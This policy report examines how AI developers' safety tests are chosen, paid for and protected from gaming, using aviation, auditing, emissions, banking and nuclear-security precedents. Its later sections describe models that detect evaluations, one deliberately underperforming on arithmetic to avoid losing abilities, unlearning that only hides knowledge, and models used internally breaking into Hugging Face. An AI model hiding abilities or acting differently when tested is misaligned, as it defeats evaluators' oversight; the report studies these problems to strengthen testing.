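Investigators for a House of Representatives committee also published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among respondents who did the FAA's work, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and banned supervisors from interfering with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference but could still retaliate against these employees through their salaries and furlough rankings.

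Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. The FAA had access to the flight tests, and flying had become very safe under decades of similar delegation. But aviation regulators could use their long experience of how aircraft fail to spot a weak assessment, while officials who oversee AI developers have much less experience to draw on.

### Inspecting the auditors

Public companies in the United States still choose and pay their own financial auditors. Congress kept that arrangement after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the choice from managers to a committee of directors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

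The Act instead created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Every firm that audits a public company must register with the Board. The Board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for the Board, so its funding does not depend on the goodwill of the audit firms.

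In 2023 the Board's inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, meaning that the auditor had signed the opinion without enough evidence. The rate fell to 39 percent in 2024, and at the four largest firms it fell from 26 percent to 20 percent. The Board tends to choose riskier audits, so these rates don't apply to audits in general, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, inspectors were finding these deficiencies more than twenty years after the Board's creation.

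Inspection seems to improve audits. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign audit firms with clients listed in the United States, some in countries that let the Board inspect them and some in countries that did not. The firms open to inspection reported more doubts about whether clients would survive and more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat.

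Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. Such a body could begin by checking basic facts, such as whether the auditor tested the released version of the model. But its inspectors would often have to decide what a good test looks like while judging someone else's, whereas the Board's inspectors can compare an audit with detailed standards that took decades to develop.

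The options for AI differ mainly in how much control they leave to the developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays? | Who decides which testers are qualified? | Can the developer go without? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer (Illinois) | Developer | Developer | Nobody in advance; the Act sets general criteria | No, from 2028 |
| Registered auditor or recognised verification organization (California) | Developer | Developer | The state keeps a register and recognises verification organizations | Yes |
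| Tester assigned by the state (proposed in California) | State | Probably the developer | The state, through licences | No, if the legislature adopts it |
| Evaluator embedded by agreement | Developer | Depends on the agreement | Developer | Yes |
| Government tester (United States) | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Yes |

### Auditors that the developer hires

Illinois requires a yearly audit but lets the developer choose the auditor. This arrangement is quick to set up, needs few state officials, and lets a developer pick someone it trusts with its secrets. A tester might also value a reputation for honesty. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat's old system, although honest auditors weren't the norm there.

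Illinois has no way to admit or expel auditors. In an opinion article in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski write that the Act requires auditors to have competence and experience but creates no licence, register or disciplinary board. They argue that large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written plan but have not yet combined this with expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models rather than certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis founded an AI assurance company that could benefit from a new profession, but the gap they describe is plain from the statute.

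The Illinois ban on shared financial interests doesn't cover every kind of dependence. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR gets computing credits and access to unreleased models from the companies it works with. Free credits may or may not count as a financial interest. Access probably matters more, because an evaluator can't do its work without it.

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants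 companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed.

A pool works only if no company can cut its contribution after a bad report. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the study didn't test whether plants would resist paying into one. The levy that funds the accounting oversight board is a better model for AI. A law could set each developer's share by its revenue and let an agency set the testers' fees.

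### California's register and its recognised organizations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that control who may audit AI systems in California, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in the state without registering. An auditor must not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, review its own earlier work, or use staff who had major responsibility for the same subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. It must also keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

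SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organizations, like those the FRONTIER Act would license. To gain state recognition, an organization must show expertise in assessing AI risk and in choosing suitable measures and methods. It must then report annually on matters such as its standards, governance and any funding that bears on its independence.

Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations and until 1 December 2027 to carry out the first stage of the register.

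The AB 1405 register will show who does this work and let the state remove an auditor that breaks the rules. But an auditor can register by filing information about its services, certifications and procedures, without proving that it can find a dangerous capability. Gujarat's old system also had qualifications, certificates and the threat of removal. The bill's independence rules cover an auditor's existing ties but not its hope of another contract.

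Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone, although an audit may help the company in court. AB 1405 defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory trial of what Heron can do tests the model rather than the company's controls, so it may fall outside the definition. If it does, the people running the most important tests might not have to register.

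The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a law for licensing AI auditors, and that legislators could consider the law in early 2027.

### Testers that the state assigns

The order of 18 September also asked for expert advice on stronger laws. Four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political theorist Rob Reich, advised the Government Operations Agency on a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor presented in Washington on 18 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), one of the report's aims is to make auditors carry out accurate risk assessments and "not just regulatory theater".

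Under California's proposals, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency). This would avoid a weakness in Illinois's rules, under which state officials receive a redacted audit report.

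CalMatters reports that the state would be able to revoke the licence of an organization that lost its independence or expertise. The experts also recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire them. This idea comes closest to the experiment in Gujarat. Another proposal would fund a public computing programme called CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. Under that proposal, the companies would still pay the auditors.

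Assigning testers without controlling their fees would solve only part of the problem. If a developer could negotiate the price or dispute the bill, a tester might still avoid upsetting it. A surcharge on fees would also make a thorough assessment more expensive than a brief one. A drafter could avoid both problems with a fixed levy, a published scale of fees, and a minimum number of days on site.

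The state would also have to be good at choosing testers. Officials who can't tell a strong biology team from a weak one might assign the cheapest or best-connected team, and developers could then say, perhaps correctly, that the result was worthless. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different skills form a consortium, which would help where no single team knows biology, computer security and corporate governance well enough.

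Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology raises a different objection in Jefferson Public Radio's report. He says that an organisation assessed only to satisfy a law tends to do the minimum, and that the assessor may find it harder to get the staff support needed for deeper changes. An assigned tester would probably have more trouble with this than one the company invited. But voluntary testing already lets companies do less than the minimum, so the objection is a better argument for giving assigned testers strong powers than for not assigning them.

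The recommendations need legislation, and legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. In a written statement, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. The rules on choosing and paying testers may get less attention, because they are harder to explain to voters and matter most before anything goes wrong.

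### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, like the METR staff member who spent three weeks at Anthropic, can see much more than other outside testers. Days after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, Newsom asked in an order for advice on requiring every large frontier developer to do the same.

The promises haven't yet become a legal duty. The November recommendations call for continuing oversight and sufficient access to the models. An embedded team could satisfy them, but other arrangements might too. Until a law requires more, each company can choose whom to let in and when to end the arrangement. Rif Saurous, a staff member at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October, after the promises, that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the companies will want to keep working with them. The remark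 is good evidence because METR has worked inside an AI company and doesn't benefit from admitting this.

The main argument for embedding testers is that they can vouch for more. At AAL-1, the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, the next level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company.

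An embedded evaluator could help reach AAL-2 because much of the risk comes from things that a model test doesn't cover, such as how staff use unreleased models or who can overrule a safety team. But being on the premises doesn't by itself raise the level of assurance, because an evaluator who sees only documents that the company selects still has to trust the company.

Long contact can also make an evaluator less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they become deeply involved in a client's interests. The results from Gujarat are encouraging, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent only about a day at a plant on each visit. The results may not hold for an evaluator who works alongside the safety team for a year.

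More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for evaluators to have full control over what they publish and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. The signatories also want developers to admit several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. With several groups, a company gains less by silencing one, and the groups can check one another. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. In a field this small, a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work, so a drafter might let recent employees advise a team but not sign its conclusions.

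### Government testers

Government testers don't depend on developers for their next contract, and they can use secret intelligence about likely attackers that private testers may never see. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this testing. By May 2026 it had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

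Hatheway argues that the centre isn't independent of the industry. The agreements are voluntary, and the centre describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A tester that developers can turn away may feel the same soft pressure as METR, even if taxpayers fund it. The centre also focuses on national security, so it may not examine risks such as weak internal oversight. It also depends on politics, since the current administration reorganised it from the former AI Safety Institute.

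Governments also struggle to hire. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs in recent years have gone into private companies, which can pay far more than public bodies. She proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding from government and philanthropy. That would reduce the testers' dependence on developers, though the institutes would still need a legal right to see the models.

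A government team could do what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, repeating a sample of another tester's work and trying to find what that tester missed. This would take far fewer people than a full assessment of every release, and it would give the government a way to compare private testers before renewing their licences. The law would have to require developers to keep the tested version of each model available and to admit the government team without advance notice, because developers could prepare for a scheduled visit.

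## How to keep a test from being prepared for

A company that knows exactly what a test will involve can prepare for it without making its product any safer. Car makers did this for years under a test that was specified in great detail.

### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Before a manufacturer could sell a new model, it had to show that a sample car met the pollution limits in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule let regulators compare cars, but it also let software recognise the test.

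In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software checked the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the car ran its pollution controls in full. On the road it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

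Volkswagen's cars passed the official test, so repeating it would not have revealed their excess emissions. Engineers at West Virginia University found them by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory.

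Most car makers could benefit from a predictable test without illegal software. The European procedure let a manufacturer test at a favourable temperature or with a fully charged battery. The ICCT compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' own fuel records and found that the gap grew from about 9 percent in 2001 to about 42 percent in 2015. A buyer who trusted the official figures would have thought cars were improving much faster than they were.

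From September 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test, with portable equipment measuring emissions in ordinary traffic. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and regulators later tightened this allowance. The EU also replaced its laboratory procedure for carbon dioxide. In German data, the gap between laboratory and on-road emissions under the new procedure rose from about 8 percent in 2018 to about 14 percent by 2022, so even a better test can become less accurate. American regulators relied more on surprise. After the Volkswagen case they told manufacturers that they would add tests under normal driving conditions, but declined to say what those tests would be.

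### German banks and their own estimates

Banks have to hold capital, money from their shareholders that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold. Supervisors approved the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

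Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German loan records to check the estimates. Supervisors had approved the models one group of loans at a time, so a firm could have loans from two banks, one whose estimate already set its capital and one whose estimate did not yet count. Although both banks were estimating the same thing, the estimates that set capital were 22 to 29 percent lower for the same firm in the same year. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

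The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the risk. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under their own models, an increase of 76 percent.

The banks underestimated defaults more on new loans than on existing ones, where lowering the estimates when the rules changed would have been easy to spot. By 2010, default estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to influence it. The underestimates were also larger at banks that were short of capital. Other explanations are possible, but it's hard to see why honest mistakes would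 follow the banks' incentives so closely.

An AI developer that picks its own benchmarks has similar discretion, without the yearly defaults that eventually expose a bank's bad estimates.

### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, leaves the largest banks less discretion in its stress test. The Fed invents a severe recession and uses its own models to project each bank's losses over nine quarters. It then adds the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio to a year of planned dividends to set an extra capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12 to 9 percent and its dividends were worth another half a point, it would need a buffer of 3.5 percent.

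The Fed published general descriptions of its models but withheld the full equations. Banking groups sued in December 2024. In a statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they said the Fed was breaking the law on how agencies make rules and denying banks due process, and that flawed models were causing needless swings in capital requirements. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed with much of this. Volkova's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that she criticised the lack of "any meaningful appeals process".

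In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models and to invite comments each year on the scenarios and any major model changes. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that outside experts would help improve the models, banks could plan better, and investors could judge banks' risks more accurately.

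Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor, had already compared full disclosure to handing out the test questions in advance. His speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes how some banks gamed the test in the late 2010s. They bought short-term financial protection that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The protection was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, it would have become too expensive to renew. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. The banks did this without having the full models, so secrecy alone didn't stop gaming either.

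Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, listed ten objections to the Fed's proposal. Banks could move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and if they all did so, the whole system would be exposed to the same mistake. They would object to models that were too strict but not to those that were too lenient. They might also put less work into their own risk management and concentrate on the Fed's models. Yearly consultation would slow changes to the test, and the Fed could never take back what it had published. Barr also calculated that three of the revised models would have made banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change to another model to offset most of that, but he doubted the offset would last.

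In February 2026, Barr said in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the stagnation he had predicted was already happening, because the Fed planned to freeze banks' buffers at old levels instead of updating them from that year's test.

He lost the argument on 30 September 2026, when the Fed's board adopted the changes by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. The final rules keep one defence against narrow preparation. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will use the one that causes the larger loss, 鲍 reported in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

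It's too early to say whether banks will game the published models as Barr expects. His alternative was to separate the test from the capital rules. Banks would face a fixed, published requirement, set higher to make up the difference, while supervisors kept the test flexible and used it to look for weaknesses. He accepted that capital requirements would then fit each bank less closely.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

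The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has tested their guards against live opponents since 1991. Mock attackers assault the plant with equipment that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* compares to a sophisticated form of laser tag. They try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to overheat the reactor core. The guards have to try to stop them, so a plant can't pass just by showing that it has a security plan.

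By 1998 the programme had covered 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and NRC evaluators had found significant weaknesses at nearly half of them, even though the plants knew when the attackers were coming. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises and that the attackers had not been trained to fight like terrorists.

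The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and introduced a redesigned programme in November 2004. In 2025 it ran 33 exercises and rated 30 as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective, so about 6 percent failed outright. The fall from the earlier figure doesn't measure how much security improved, because that figure counted plants rather than exercises and the rules changed in between. Some of the fall probably reflects real improvement, and some may reflect practice at this kind of exercise.

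A test with a live opponent is much less useful if the defenders know the attack plan. In 2004 the inspector general of the US Department of Energy found that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks shortly before an exercise. The inspector general considered the results unreliable. Announcing only the date does less damage, since the guards still have to respond to an attack they haven't seen.

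The nuclear programme is moving towards tests that operators run themselves. NRC staff proposed two exercises per inspection and letting operators write the scenarios, subject to the agency's approval. According to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, this would have cut annual inspection hours from 287 to between 149 and 170. In April 2026 the commissioners went further and decided to phase out NRC-led drills by 2028, after which NRC staff will observe one exercise run by the operator (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

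The NRC argues that its revisions use resources better and that it will still review and approve the scenarios. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, critics call the new exercises a "stage-managed event" and point out the conflict of interest. The critics have the stronger argument on independence. An operator that designs its own attack may unintentionally avoid its weakest gate, because the people planning the attack are the same ones who overlooked that gate when they planned the defence.

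### Leaked questions and known tests

AI developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes test questions. A model that has seen the questions can score well by remembering the answers. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote 1,000 new problems to match a well-known set of school mathematics questions. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little difference.

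If the questions in a dangerous-capability test leak, a model can look more dangerous than it is, and a developer may then dismiss every high score as memorisation. A leak can also make a model look safer in comparison with its predecessor. If the previous model had seen the questions and the imaginary model Heron had not, Heron could know much more about biology and still score lower.

The usual answer is a private test set, which checkers can run alongside older tests to look for leaks. Suppose Heron answers 30 percent of unseen questions correctly, and 40 of the 100 questions in an old test have leaked. If Heron remembers all the leaked answers, it scores about 58 percent on the old test and 30 percent on a new test of the same difficulty, an obvious gap. If only ten questions have leaked, it scores about 37 percent on the old test. With 100 questions in each test, a gap of 7 points could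 easily be chance, so checkers could miss a small leak.

Private questions also become less private when a tester sends them to a model on the developer's computers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British institute's first year of testing, therefore recommends guarantees that developers won't record what testers send. It also says that testers shouldn't have to reveal their full methods. Testers usually can't check whether a developer has recorded their questions, so the safest course is to use the most valuable ones rarely, or to run the model on computers the developer doesn't control.

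A developer that knows what type of test is coming can train a model for it without seeing the questions. For example, it might remove the facts that a public weapons benchmark covers and leave related knowledge in place. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested methods for making models forget facts by training the models on some of the forgotten facts and checking whether the others came back. This recovered 88 percent of the original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

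Testers can change the tasks without notice, for example by testing a different step of the same attack or asking for a plan instead of a multiple-choice answer. This makes it harder to compare one year's results with the next, since a lower score may only mean that the new tasks are harder. Keeping some old tasks in each round helps. Good new tasks are also expensive to write in biology, where specialists have to check each answer.

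### Models that notice the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test, but an AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, because test prompts often look artificial. This ability, called evaluation awareness, matters most for tests of behavior, since a model that behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test will pass and then behave differently in use.

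Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, against 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. In the same year Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 58 percent of Apollo's scenarios, compared with 22 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo's figures leave out cases where a model noticed the test but didn't mention it. Newer models have replaced all of these and may well be better at recognizing tests.

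Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying anonymised requests from real users to a new model. This works well for ordinary behaviour, but few real users ask for help causing a pandemic, so the most important tests will still look unusual. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also suppress the signals that accompany awareness of a test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests its awareness had improved some of its earlier results. However, researchers can't be sure they have found all the relevant signals.

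A model that recognises a test can also deliberately do badly. In December 2024 Apollo gave models arithmetic questions along with documents suggesting that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of their abilities. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right when it had a reason to do well and 34 percent when it had a reason to do badly. Apollo built the situation to provoke this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often models underperform on purpose in real assessments.

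The best defence is a second team like the one proposed earlier, especially if it can train the model further. In a 2025 exercise by UK AISI, one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify them. Questioning the models didn't reliably reveal which ones were hiding something, but training those models on a single correct example of the task consistently restored their full performance. The same training sometimes improved ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. That matters little for a safety decision, because the higher score is the better estimate either way. But the method needs a correct example to train on, and for some dangerous tasks nobody has one or wants to create one.

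### Checking what customers get

A developer could also prepare by giving testers a different model from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It ranked second, while the version that anyone could download later ranked 32nd. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, and the ranking measured popularity, not danger, but the same substitution would invalidate a dangerous-capability test.

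The countermeasure resembles the West Virginia road tests. A checker can buy access through an ordinary account and repeat some tasks from the official assessment. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the checker asks why. This can't measure abilities that the safeguards block, because an ordinary customer can't switch the safeguards off. It also can't test models that the developer uses only internally.

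Checks after release should also continue as the product changes. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again when a developer adds tools such as web search or lets users train the model further, or when outsiders find new ways to get more out of it. Late findings are much less useful for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

### Who can test without being invited

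The European Commission has the strongest legal power to test a frontier model directly. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether it complies, or when the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks the same fines as one that breaks the testing rules.

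These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, some of which asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, an evaluation under Article 92 could follow if the answers are insufficient, but the Office has not announced one.

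Article 92 doesn't provide for surprise evaluations. The Office must consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation, and its request for access must give the purpose, the reasons and a deadline, so a developer will usually know that an evaluation is coming and roughly what it concerns. The Office can still choose the tasks, and nothing obvious stops it from first testing the public version through an ordinary account.

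The British and American institutes have less legal power, since they test unreleased models only by agreement, but an agreement can still give them a great deal. The AI Security Institute asks for much of the grey-box access described earlier and regular discussions with the developer's own testers. Before it gets access, it prepares its tests and drafts how it will report the results, which makes it harder to adjust the standard afterwards. It needs several weeks for its deepest tests, which a developer in a hurry to release may not allow.

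Both institutes can test a released model without an agreement with its developer, as the American one did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. This is easiest when the developer has published the model's weights, because testers can then run it on their own computers, remove its safeguards and keep their questions private. They can learn more about such a model on their own than about most closed models whose developers cooperate.

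### How much the developer should know

Secrecy has drawbacks for the public as well as for developers. If outsiders can't examine a test, they can't tell the regulator that it is measuring the wrong thing. Officials could also use a secret standard to favour one company, and a company can't contest a result that it isn't allowed to see. The banks had a good argument against secrecy because a number from a hidden formula directly set how much capital they had to hold.

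A law can meet most of that objection by publishing the standard and keeping the individual tasks secret, just as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam. Heron's developer would know which attackers it had to consider, what level of help would count as dangerous and how the tester would score the answers.

| Part of the assessment | When the developer learns it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers, capability threshold, scoring rules and minimum testing effort | Before training | It can plan, budget and object |
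| General skills, such as solving problems at the laboratory bench | Before the test | It can prepare its own tests of the same skills |
| Individual questions and tasks | After the result, if it contests the result | Earlier knowledge would let it train for them |
| Which skills a second team will examine, and when | When the team starts | It can't concentrate its preparation there |

Even with a published syllabus, a developer might train its model to hide the listed skills. The later rows of the table make hiding them riskier, because the second team might test a skill or use a method that the developer didn't expect.

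Each appeal exposes some questions, so a regulator with only a few hundred good ones can't allow many appeals. It could let independent specialists examine the disputed questions in confidence, which would also work for questions too dangerous to publish. The specialists would have to be free to say that a question was bad, and the regulator would have to correct the score if they did.

Barr's proposal to separate the test from the binding requirement could also work for AI. A bad result on a secret test would require the developer to explain it or run a further test under published rules, but would not by itself be a violation. Developers would have much less reason to complain about hidden standards, and the regulator could change its tasks as quickly as the models change. This process would take longer than an automatic rule, so the law would need a deadline for the developer's answer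 and a way to restrict a dangerous model in the meantime.

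## What should follow a weak or wrong assessment

A regulator may fault an assessment because the developer ran a test too weak to support its conclusion, tested well but was still wrong, or misstated what it found. A law that punishes all three alike gives an honest developer a reason to test less. The American state laws avoid this by not punishing honest errors, but they also impose no consequence for a weak test that the developer describes accurately.

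### Evidence from inspections

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied a Californian programme that randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent relative to the uninspected group. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or business survival.

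Choosing workplaces to inspect at random matters because inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened, and injuries there would probably fall anyway. The study can't show whether employers were responding to penalties, the inspector's advice or the prospect of another visit. It also relied on compensation claims, which record ordinary injuries in large numbers, and nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI.

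*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. It covers American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to audit themselves under the federal policy that Pfaff and Sanchirico examined. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

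Plants chose whether to make the commitment, so this is weaker evidence than random inspection. But it suggests that a regulator should inspect often and threaten only developers that have already failed, since a company that makes a promise under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. It also suggests that self-regulation works worst for the companies that most need to change.

### Testing again, and waiting to release

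An order to test again is the mildest consequence and fits a weak test well. The regulator doesn't have to prove wrongdoing, and a developer can avoid the order by testing properly the first time. The order loses most of its force once the product is on sale. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) followed 614 studies that drug companies owed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after approvals in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, long after a frontier model would be obsolete, companies had completed about 54 percent of the studies and had not started 20 percent.

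Delaying the release until the new result arrives gives the developer a strong reason to finish. It also puts pressure on the tester, because every extra week of work costs the developer sales. A delay may do nothing about internal use, and OpenAI's models were being used internally when they broke into Hugging Face.

The regulator needs a deadline too, or a slow office could hold back a harmless model indefinitely. But deadlines can make reviewers careless. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, reported that drugs approved in the last two months before the FDA's deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA analysts disputed the data. A drafter could reduce this risk by allowing only a limited release after a missed deadline, for example to vetted customers with all filters on, while the review continues.

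### False statements and signatures

Penalties for false statements suit a developer that lies, and they make the true statements in a model report more believable. They can also lead companies to disclose less. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Rogers and Van Buskirk examined companies that faced 827 class actions over their disclosures. They found no evidence that these companies improved their disclosures afterwards, and consistent evidence that they gave investors less information. An AI law can limit this by listing what a model report must contain, so that omissions are also violations.

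Some laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, hold executives personally responsible. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must sign its financial reports, and they can face up to 10 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report, or up to 20 for doing so wilfully. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. This second duty is the more useful one to copy, because it weakens the incentive to stay ignorant that Wagner described among chemical manufacturers.

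The measured effects are mixed. In June 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that investors barely reacted to the sworn statements, perhaps because they already knew which companies to doubt. Hirtle (2006) studied only 42 bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose. Banks' accounts are hard for outsiders to read, so investors may learn more from a bank's sworn statement than from another company's.

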